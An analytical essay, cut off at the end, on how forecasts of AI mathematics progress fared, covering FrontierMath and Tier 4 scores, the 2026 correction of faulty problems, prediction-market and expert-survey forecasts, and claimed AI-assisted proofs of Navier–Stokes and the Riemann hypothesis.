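Forecasts with a later deadline changed less than one might expect from the news. Manifold's market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 40% on 15 November 2024, soon after the benchmark's release. It was at 29% on 16 December, four days before the o3 announcement, and at 34% on 24 November 2025. The best score rose greatly between the last two dates, but nearly half the time left before the deadline also passed.

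### What models had solved at least once

In October 2025, Epoch AI asked how many FrontierMath problems any model had solved at least once. If a model solves a problem occasionally, a slightly better model might solve it every time. This reasoning only works if lucky guesses are rare, as they are on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent. The table shows the share of the 290 problems that each model solved at least once in a given number of runs.

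| Number of runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

GPT-5 also tended to solve the same problems from run to run. One run solved 85 problems on average, and two runs together solved 101, so two runs had about 2 × 85 − 101 = 69 problems in common. A problem that GPT-5 solved once therefore had about an 81% chance of being solved again in another run. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to solve each of the 290 problems, that chance would have been only 29%, and 32 runs would have solved practically all of them.

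Some earlier evidence suggested that each doubling of the number of runs adds a constant amount to the share of problems solved, in which case enough runs would solve every problem. For GPT-5, however, each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before. If this pattern continued, GPT-5 would solve less than 50% of the problems no matter how many runs it had. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none.

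This can't prove that the problems were out of reach. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

Adding runs of other models raised the total to 165 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI then estimated that unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add 7 points and those of the other models about 6, for a limit of roughly 70%. Epoch AI acknowledged that the 6 points were a guess.

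It attributed another 10% to errors in the problems, which left about 20% that were sound but too hard for the models of the time. The 10% was meant to be a cautious allowance, but it was probably too low, since the 2026 revision corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

### How to forecast with a ceiling

A forecaster can split a future score into two parts. Let r be the share of the previously solved problems that a new model gets right in one run, and s the share it gets right of the problems that no model had solved. Then

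score = 0.57r + 0.43s.

In October, the best single run scored 29%, so r was about 51% and s was zero. A new model could reach 40.7% without solving any new problems by raising r to about 71%. That was a large improvement for ten weeks, but not implausible, which suggests that the 57% probability assigned to scores under 35% was somewhat too pessimistic.

To score 85%, even a model that solved all the old problems every time would also have needed to solve 65% of the new ones. If a tenth of all the problems had wrong answers and none of these had been solved, it would have needed about 85% of the new problems that could be solved. A forecaster who did this calculation in October could have given a very low probability to a score of 85% by the end of the year, whatever the trend in scores.

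A new model may solve problems that all earlier ones failed, so the 57% shouldn't be treated as a maximum. It also needs adjusting to the test conditions. If the rules exclude web search, for example, it is safer to leave out the 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent had solved, which lowers the figure to 52%. The observed 57% is also easy to confuse with the estimated limit. One trader on Manifold said existing models could together get "as high as 70%", and another pointed out that they had actually solved 57%.

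Steinhardt's group had used the same idea in its 2022 forecast of MATH scores. Epoch AI had projected a FrontierMath score of 70% in the first half of 2026, and considered this more believable after finding that models had already collectively solved 57% of the problems. By the formula above, a model that always solved those problems would still need to solve about 30% of the others to reach 70%.

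Epoch AI suggested checking which problems account for any rise in the score. If earlier models sometimes solved them, the new model is more reliable, and the remaining room for that kind of progress is limited. If many are problems that no earlier model had solved, the forecaster needs to estimate the ceiling again.

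## FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026

In both February and May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 4% chance that the year's best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 would reach 90%. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for its GPT-6 Astra model. Epoch AI had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems between the forecasts and that result, so the forecast error reflects changes to the test as well as AI progress.

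### Scores on the original problems

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI reports that xAI's Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private problems that month, but eight of its attempts hit technical errors, which usually counted as failures.

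Luck has a large effect on scores this low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro in autumn 2025. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four of them both times, for a total of eight different problems.

| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 2 or 3 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
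| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41, corrected set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41, corrected set |

Small repairs were already changing scores in January, when Epoch AI fixed a fault in its grader for one problem and in the statement of another. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right after the fixes, which raised its score by about four percentage points.

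GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a problem that no model had solved before. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* reports that the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, so the problem may have been easier than its author intended.

OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. If leaked answers had helped the model, it should have done better on the 28. If both groups were equally hard, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

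### What traders expected

The Manifold market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copies a question from AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. The market was small, with 24 traders on 23 February and 33 on 9 May.

| Best score in 2026 | 23 February | 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
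| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The median rose from 64% to 68%, assuming probability is spread evenly within each band, while the record rose from 31% to 38%. Traders had already expected further gains, so the new record justified only a small revision. One commented on Manifold that the market had already reflected GPT-5.4's scores, and another admitted they had probably overreacted.

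The 4% for the top band looks reasonable given what traders knew. According to a comment in the May copy, the "best of all models" was 20 of 48 problems, which seems to count every problem that any model had solved. Even a model that solved all 20 would have had to solve 83% of the other 28 in less than eight months to score 90%.

### Converting an index into a score

A forecaster can also start from general AI progress instead of the scores on one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, 37 of them in January 2026, into one number for each model. Ajeya Cotra used it for her 2026 forecasts, published on Planned Obsolescence:

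1. The highest index value was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the record had been growing by 15.5 points a year. She predicted 169 for the end of 2026.
2. An index of 169 corresponded to a score of about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3.
3. She lowered this to about 80%, because progress probably slows as a benchmark approaches saturation.

For Tier 4, which was still far from saturation, her median was whatever score the index implied.

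The conversion relies on an S-shaped curve. Write s for the score, C for the model's index, D for the index at which a model would score 50% on the benchmark, and a for the steepness of the curve. Then

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a(C − D).

Each extra index point therefore multiplies the odds, s/(1 − s), by the same factor. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3, which is odds of 0.61, and a score of 85% is odds of 5.67. Cotra's 15-point rise multiplies the odds by about 9.2, an increase of about 16% per point.

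Suppose the Tier 4 curve is equally steep. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% there is odds of 0.235, and

0.235 × 9.2 ≈ 2.2,

which is a score of about 68%, the same as the market's median in May. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because of the ±6-point margin on Gemini 3 Pro's score. Starting from 13% or 25% instead would move the forecast to about 58% or 75%.

The conversion becomes unreliable near the ceiling. It assumes that a score of 100% is possible, which isn't true if some stored answers are wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, a model that solves 85% of the other problems scores 76.5%. The curve also flattens. Five more index points raise an expected score of 85% to 92%, but the next five raise it only to 96%, a gain of less than two problems on a 41-problem test. A score in this range is therefore a poor measure of a model's capability. The last few problems may also be hard for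 reasons the index doesn't measure.

### How the June correction changed the test

On 11 May, two days after the second market copy, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After people checked the flags, the share rose to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, leaving 43 problems. Two of these are public, so scores now cover the other 41.

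If every fault caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have received credit for only about 29 of the original 48 private problems, or 60%. In May, traders had given a 73% chance to scores of 60% or more. Most of their probability was therefore on scores that models probably could not achieve unless someone corrected the test.

As many as 19 of the 28 problems that apparently no model had solved by May may have been faulty, which would have left only nine sound problems for AI to solve for the first time.

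Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar on the corrected set but all scores rose. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 led with 88%.

### Better problems or better models?

On 9 May, the first market gave a 16% chance to a Tier 4 score of at least 80% in 2026. By 16 June, four days after the correction, traders in a different market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance at 98.9%. The two markets have different rules, but both concern the year's best score, so the estimated chance of roughly the same event rose by about 83 percentage points in five weeks.

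The prices can't show what caused the rise, because the warning about errors, the corrected problems and Fable 5's score all appeared between the two dates. Epoch AI published the last two on the same day.

Scores of the same model on both versions are more informative. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article that collects figures from several leaderboards, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 35.4% on the old set and 72.5% on the new one. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

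- On the old set, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 48 problems, or 35%.
- Removing seven faulty problems that it had failed makes this 17 of 41, or 41%.
- If it then solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%.

The correction can explain nearly all of the gain, but only if GPT-5.5 solved almost every corrected problem. This is plausible if the model had already been finding the right answers but was marked wrong because the stored answers were incorrect. The small remainder could come from luck or different test settings. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a slightly higher score for GPT-5.5, about 75%.

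The same arithmetic gives a rough split for the record, which rose by 50 points between March and June. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 problems could have become at most 30 of 41, or 73%, without any improvement in the model. The correction therefore explains at most about 36 of the 50 points, and stronger models explain at least 15. (This leaves out a score of 48% that Google's AI co-mathematician reached in May, because it ran without the limits on computing power that applied to other models.)

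The correction probably explains even more of the jump in price. A score of 80% was close to impossible without it. If the problems had been corrected but Fable 5 had not been released, the best score would have been GPT-5.5 Pro's 78%, or 32 of 41 problems. That is one problem short of the threshold, with more than six months left. If traders had then put the chance of reaching 80% at 90%, the correction would account for 74 of the 83 points and Fable 5 for nine.

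### Astra's 97.6%

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's changelog lists no corrections after June, so this gain reflects a stronger model, unlike most of the earlier gain.

A score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Leaked answers alone could not have produced this score, because Epoch AI withheld 20 problems from OpenAI. Even if all seven removed problems were among those 20, 13 would remain, and a model that missed only one problem overall must have solved at least 12 of them.

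By 12 September, Astra had also solved the last remaining problem. AI systems had then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, according to 量子位. The test can still distinguish between weaker models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5, at 73.2%, and Fable 5 in OpenAI's table, but a model better than Astra could score only slightly higher. Epoch AI had already announced a successor, listed in its *AI in math*, in which AI systems must prove or disprove 68 statements that were open as of August 2026.

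The forecast of the index itself was good. The record was 154 in mid-December 2025, and growing at 15.5 points a year, it would reach about 166 nine months later. Barry and Lee (2026) report that value for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The conversion to a Tier 4 score went badly wrong, however. With the same curve as before, an index of 166 implies a score of about 58%, almost 40 points too low. Two adjustments close most of the gap:

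- Astra is better at mathematics than its overall index suggests. Barry and Lee give it 170 on a version of the index for mathematics alone, which would imply about 72% if Gemini 3 Pro's value on that version was also 154.
- The correction multiplied GPT-5.5's odds by 4.8. Applying the same factor here raises the 72% to about 92%.

The remaining difference is about two problems. This explanation comes from hindsight, and it is partly circular if the mathematics index includes FrontierMath results. Still, it suggests that a forecaster could have predicted general AI progress almost perfectly yet missed the Tier 4 score by 40 points, mainly because the curve had been fitted to faulty problems.

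### Annulling a question or accepting the new test

In *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, Metaculus asked for the best results before September 2026 on four benchmarks, including Tier 4. The question group had 143 forecasters. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 question, most likely because the test had changed while the question was open. Otherwise, Metaculus would have scored forecasts about the old problems, many of which were impossible to get right, against a result from the repaired set.

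Under its rules, the Manifold market resolves on an updated version of the benchmark if Epoch AI releases one "with comparable difficulty". Whether the corrected set qualifies depends on whether difficulty means difficulty for people or for AI models. The problems are about as hard for people as intended, but GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled. Accepting the corrected set seems the more natural reading, because wrong stored answers were never meant to be part of the challenge. Lifland has the final say, and he also has to judge whether Astra's computing costs were comparable to the wages of people doing the same work. The market runs until 31 December.

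The forecasts' scores depend heavily on this choice. The *ranked probability score* suits forecasts in bands because it penalises a near miss less than a distant one. For each boundary between bands, it squares the difference between the forecast probability that the result lies below the boundary and the outcome, which is 1 if the result does lie below it and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. The table compares the actual result with a hypothetical one in which Epoch AI never corrected the problems and the best score was 55%. The last column shows a forecast that gives each of the eight bands the same probability.

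| Result | February forecast | May forecast | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% on the corrected set | 2.28 | 2.04 | 2.19 |
| 55% on the old set | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

On the corrected set, the May forecast scores better than the February one and slightly better than an uninformed forecast. On the old set, the February forecast scores better than the May one and appears to do reasonably well. Annulling the question would remove both forecasts from the record.

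Annulment protects forecasters from a change that they had little reason to expect. In May, traders put the chance of a score of 80% or more at 16%, a forecast that gets a Brier score of 0.71 if the event happens. If a forecaster's other nine questions average 0.10, including this one raises the average to 0.16, largely because other people made mistakes in writing mathematics problems.

But annulments can also distort a track record if they aren't random. Errors in a very hard test are difficult to find until AI becomes good enough to help check the answers, as it did in Epoch AI's review. Benchmarks may therefore need major corrections more often when AI is improving quickly. A platform that annuls the affected questions will lose some cases where forecasters underestimated progress, and its users will look better calibrated than they were.

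A question writer could avoid much of this by asking for the score on the problems that a revision leaves unchanged. Tier 4 had 31 of these, including any public ones. The result would be noisier, but it would measure AI on the same problems throughout.

### What LEAP's forecasts for 2030 refer to

In 2025, 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The panel's question refers to the problems as they stood in April 2025, and the Tier 4 set dates from July, so Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 doesn't resolve it.

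The threshold is less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute says saturation means that AI can solve, on its own, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Taken literally, this requires AI to solve little more than half of such problems, which is a weaker condition than saturation in the usual sense.

Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 in June 2026, four and a half years before the panel's date. That score easily meets the literal description and comes fairly close to meeting the stricter one. Most of the experts and nearly all of the public therefore seem to have expected much slower progress.

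The result could be quite different on the original problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, so if a perfect model lost a point for each faulty problem, it would score only about 57%. When the Forecasting Research Institute resolves the question, it will have to decide whether "the problems as they stood in April 2025" includes their wrong answers. If the wrong answers are included, an expert who forecast 90% for 2030 could be right about AI's ability and still miss the recorded score by more than 30 points.

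## AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasters cannot extrapolate from earlier scores for a Millennium Prize Problem as they can for a benchmark. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, about a month after AI's first olympiad gold medals. The experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the six open problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by each of three dates.

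| Date | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65.4% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The bottom tenth of experts gave a chance of about 10% for 2040. The expert groups, the superforecasters and the public all made similar forecasts, so most of the disagreement was within groups.

Mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in the first 25 years of the prize, which implies about a 4% chance of a solution each year. At that rate, the chance of a solution is 18% within five years and 46% within fifteen. The median expert's 20% for 2030 is therefore roughly what we would expect if mathematics continues at its old pace and AI helps with whatever people solve.

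### What high and low forecasters argued

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP reports that people with high forecasts often treated his statement as strong evidence, while people with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it or dismissed such corporate statements. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

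The two sides also disagreed about what success on easier problems showed. One mathematician wrote that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several forecasters pointed out that models solved less than 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4, but that argument no longer held a year later, when GPT-6 Astra solved nearly the whole set.

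One respondent raised a more technical doubt about training, and thought that training a model to surpass experts might be a different kind of task from training it to match them. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be scored, and forecasters with high estimates emphasised that mathematics is verifiable. Lean can check a proof that no person has seen before, which partly answers the doubt. But only valid proofs earn a reward, so a model that never completes one learns little from the checker.

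### One superforecaster's 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a co-author of the LEAP paper, explains his own forecasts in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He starts with the question's wording, in which "substantially assist" means that five mathematicians who specialise in the field would agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. "Solved" means that the Clay Institute has recognised the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

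For recognition by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland thought the chance of this negligible and answered 2%. A solution published as late as 2028 could still qualify by the end of 2030, so some forecasters who gave low probabilities were wrong to think the waiting period made recognition by then almost impossible too.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median forecast of both the experts and the superforecasters, and 80% for 2040. The Hassabis statement influenced him most, so his forecast depended partly on whether he believed the head of an AI company. He also expected very powerful AI by 2040. He rejected a base rate of one solution in 25 years because the problems are about a century old on average. One solution in about 700 problem-years implies a chance of only 4% within five years and 12% within fifteen, so almost all of his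 forecast came from expecting AI to speed up progress.

The two-year rule makes the published medians hard to interpret, because forecasters with very different views of AI can give the same answer. One forecaster might answer 20% after giving a 50% chance that an AI solution is in print by the end of 2028 and a 40% chance that Clay then recognises it in time. Another might overlook the rule and answer 20% because they give AI a 20% chance of finding a proof by 2030.

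### Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked Metaculus users about the order of events. On 23 November 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem to fall. This says little about speed, since someone could give 38% whether they expected that solution in 2027 or 2033.

The same copy shows a median forecast of September 2031 for the next solution by anyone, with quartiles of October 2028 and February 2036. It also shows that a smaller group of 21 people had medians of May 2052 for Yang–Mills, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP.

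The Metaculus question on the Millennium Prize Problems requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast was December 2033 on 23 February 2025. By 23 November the median had moved 18 months later, to June 2035, although AI had won olympiad gold in between. The upper quartile moved earlier over the same period, from June 2046 to March 2044.

This may only reflect who answered, because there were so few forecasters. Their number rose from 14 to 20, and recency weighting gives the newest six about 61% of the total weight.

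In the February copy, the Metaculus community gave a 39% chance to dates before 2030. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% on 12 July 2025. Both forecasts are higher than LEAP's 20%, even though the questions require more autonomy than LEAP's does. Different groups made the forecasts, but the rules could also explain some of the gap. A journal paper from 2029 would count for Metaculus and Manifold but not for LEAP, because Clay could not recognise it by the end of 2030.

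Traders at least rated the right problem most likely to be solved first. On 30 October 2025, Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* gave Navier–Stokes a 4% chance, the Riemann hypothesis 2%, and each of the three other listed problems 1%.

### What OpenAI claimed about Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, they are

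∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring.

The Navier–Stokes prize question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. Clay accepts a proof of any of four statements. Statements A and B say that without an outside force the flow stays smooth forever, in infinite space (A) and in space that repeats (B). Statements C and D say that a smooth flow with a smooth outside force can break down in infinite space (C) and in space that repeats (D). OpenAI claims to have proved C and D with a fluid that starts at rest. In the claimed proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

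Finding some force that produces a breakdown is easy. One can choose any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for f. The difficulty is that f must stay smooth while the other terms become infinite, so these terms have to cancel almost perfectly. A simpler equation, x′ = x² + f, shows the idea:

- If x = 1/(1 − t), then x′ and x² are both 1/(1 − t)². They become infinite at t = 1 but cancel exactly, so f is zero.
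- If x = 2/(1 − t), then f must be −2/(1 − t)². The force itself becomes infinite, which the prize rules would not allow.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to build such breakdowns from an infinite sequence of layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force could be too rough to meet the prize's conditions. OpenAI's proof appears to overcome this last obstacle.

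About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the Navier-Stokes proof. OpenAI says they finished about 88 hours after it launched the first agents, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The company had tried all the open Millennium problems. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." It was reasonable for forecasters outside the company not to expect a proof that week either.

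### What the Lean version establishes

If Lean accepts a proof, the statement written in the code is true, but people still have to confirm that it is the statement Clay posed. If the code left out the requirement that the force be smooth, for example, Lean would correctly certify a much easier theorem.

The Lean check also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Journal reviewers therefore can't rely on the Lean check to judge the paper. Forecasting questions that require peer review may stay open for a long time even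 if the theorem is true.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, no person had yet read the whole argument.

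Two further claims are harder to assess. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have shown that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. They had not released a data file that others need to check a key step.

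### Who did the work

OpenAI's announcement came hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge released AI-assisted results on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster said OpenAI had begun its effort only after learning of their progress. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts, which they kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted the effort but says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. At first it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said its own investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the solution used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math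 breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The dispute affects forecasts because several forecasting questions limit what people may contribute. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and assigned different statements to different groups of agents. When the agents solved a version of the Euler problem, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another.

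Manifold's rules for the 2030 question allow people to prompt the model but not to add new mathematical insights. According to OpenAI, the insights came from the agents or from published work, so the proof probably qualifies. The phrase "operating independently" in the Metaculus question is harder to reconcile with this much steering. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that the OpenAI paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models "working together".

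LEAP's condition sounds easier, but it could also cause problems. The five mathematicians must agree that the result was probably impossible without AI. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed most of the strategy, and Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to do this themselves. A judge who thinks people were close to the result might vote no, even if AI completed the remaining work alone.

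The Riemann proof is the reverse case, with better verification but a weaker claim to autonomy. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says he guided the project to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude's work should easily count as substantial assistance, but the proof seems to fail a rule against human insights.

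### The criteria applied to OpenAI's claim

Two more Manifold markets show how much the conditions vary. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* stood at 39% on 24 May 2025, with only ten traders. *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* concerns the team behind the Hassabis statement. The table shows the status of OpenAI's claim on 4 December 2026.

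| Question | AI's role | Peer review | Acceptance | Deadline | Position of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Solves or substantially assists | Qualifying publication | Clay recognition | 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Too late for 2027, open for the others |
| Metaculus, independent AI | Works independently | Required | Journal publication | Runs to 2070 | No peer-reviewed paper, autonomy doubtful |
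| isinlor, next problem | Solves it | Not in the title | Not in the title | Forecasts close at the end of 2029 | Depends on when a problem counts as solved |
| Manifold, before 2030 | Produces the whole argument, no human insights | Required, unless Clay accepts the proof | Journal or Clay | Before 2030 | Autonomy probably met, evidence not yet |
| Manifold, before 2032 | Principal solver | Required | General acceptance, not Clay | End of 2031 | Role probably met, the rest not yet |
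| Manifold, DeepMind | Not specified | Not required | Agreement of experts | By 2027 | Does not count, wrong team |

No question in the table was clearly ready to resolve YES, although the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) had said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". The announcement called the institute's process "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said that the principles behind its rules remain valid, including "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A Lean certificate cannot supply that acceptance. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Martin Bridson, the institute's president, has said that the rules date from before AI, and the institute had not decided whether to award the Riemann prize.

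Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, said he was thrilled that it was solved. But UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, says people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as the Riemann proof.

LEAP's 2027 question should resolve NO, even though AI may have solved a Millennium Prize Problem well before the deadline. The two-year wait would last until September 2028 even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement. Mayland, who took the rules into account, forecast 2% and would get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, while the median expert's 10% would get 0.01. If the question had asked only whether AI would find a correct proof by the deadline, and OpenAI's proof is correct, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.81.

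The 2030 forecast could still resolve either way. Clay recognised the solution of the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after its publication, and a similar delay would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof after 2033. OpenAI also says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, so it has less reason than most authors to seek journal publication quickly. The 60% median forecast for 2040 now looks too low, since there are two serious candidates and 14 years left.

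### How forecasts moved after the claim

The last dated forecasts for the questions in the table are from 2025, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to OpenAI's announcement or whether any of the questions has since resolved. A different Manifold question, on whether AI would produce a solution by the end of June 2025, had already resolved NO. Its list of open problems mistakenly included "the Diophantine Equation" in place of P versus NP.

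One indirect sign of a later forecast is Yudkowsky's remark after the Riemann announcement, reported by thezvi, that forecasters had "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". He doesn't name the platform. If he meant the Metaculus question that showed December 2059 a year before, its median had moved about 24 years earlier, presumably in part because of Navier–Stokes, but was still about nine years too late.

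Question writers could date a solution by when the proof was published rather than when it was accepted. The Manifold question about the year of the first AI solution does this by using the date of the first public preprint or journal paper. If reviewers eventually accept OpenAI's proof as the AI's own work, the answer should be 2026, even if traders have to wait until 2029 for that decision.

### A count of solved problems in May 2026

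Metaculus also asked how many problems solved by AI the official FrontierMath Open Problems index would show on 1 May 2026, a question about unsolved mathematics that was much easier to settle. It had 118 forecasters and three possible answers, and it resolved as "1 or fewer". In a copy from 4 June, the forecast was 29.3% for exactly two and 8.1% for more than two, which leaves 62.6% for the correct answer if the three added up to 100%. As a yes-or-no forecast of that answer, this has a Brier score of 0.14.

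The forecasters were right to lean towards little progress. The question depended only on the number shown in the index, so nobody had to judge whether an AI had worked independently. That makes it quick to resolve, but a solution not recorded in the index by 1 May wouldn't count.

The result was also a poor predictor of the rest of the year because it covered the models available in spring. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim on 28 August and announced the proof eleven days later.

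## Calibration across many AI questions

People remember the forecasts that failed badly. In a set of twenty perfectly calibrated forecasts, the outcome that most exceeds expectations will on average fall at the 95th percentile of its forecast, so one famous underestimate is weak evidence of bias. A better test uses a set of questions chosen before the answers were known.

### Finding bias with percentiles

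One can test the calibration of numeric forecasts by finding the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance to a score of 60% or less and the score is 60%, the outcome is at the 70th percentile. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth of outcomes below the 10th percentile, a fifth below the 20th, and so on. Outcomes that bunch near the top suggest that the forecasts were too low, while outcomes that bunch at both ends suggest that the distributions were too narrow.

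Suppose the outcomes of ten benchmark questions fall at these percentiles:

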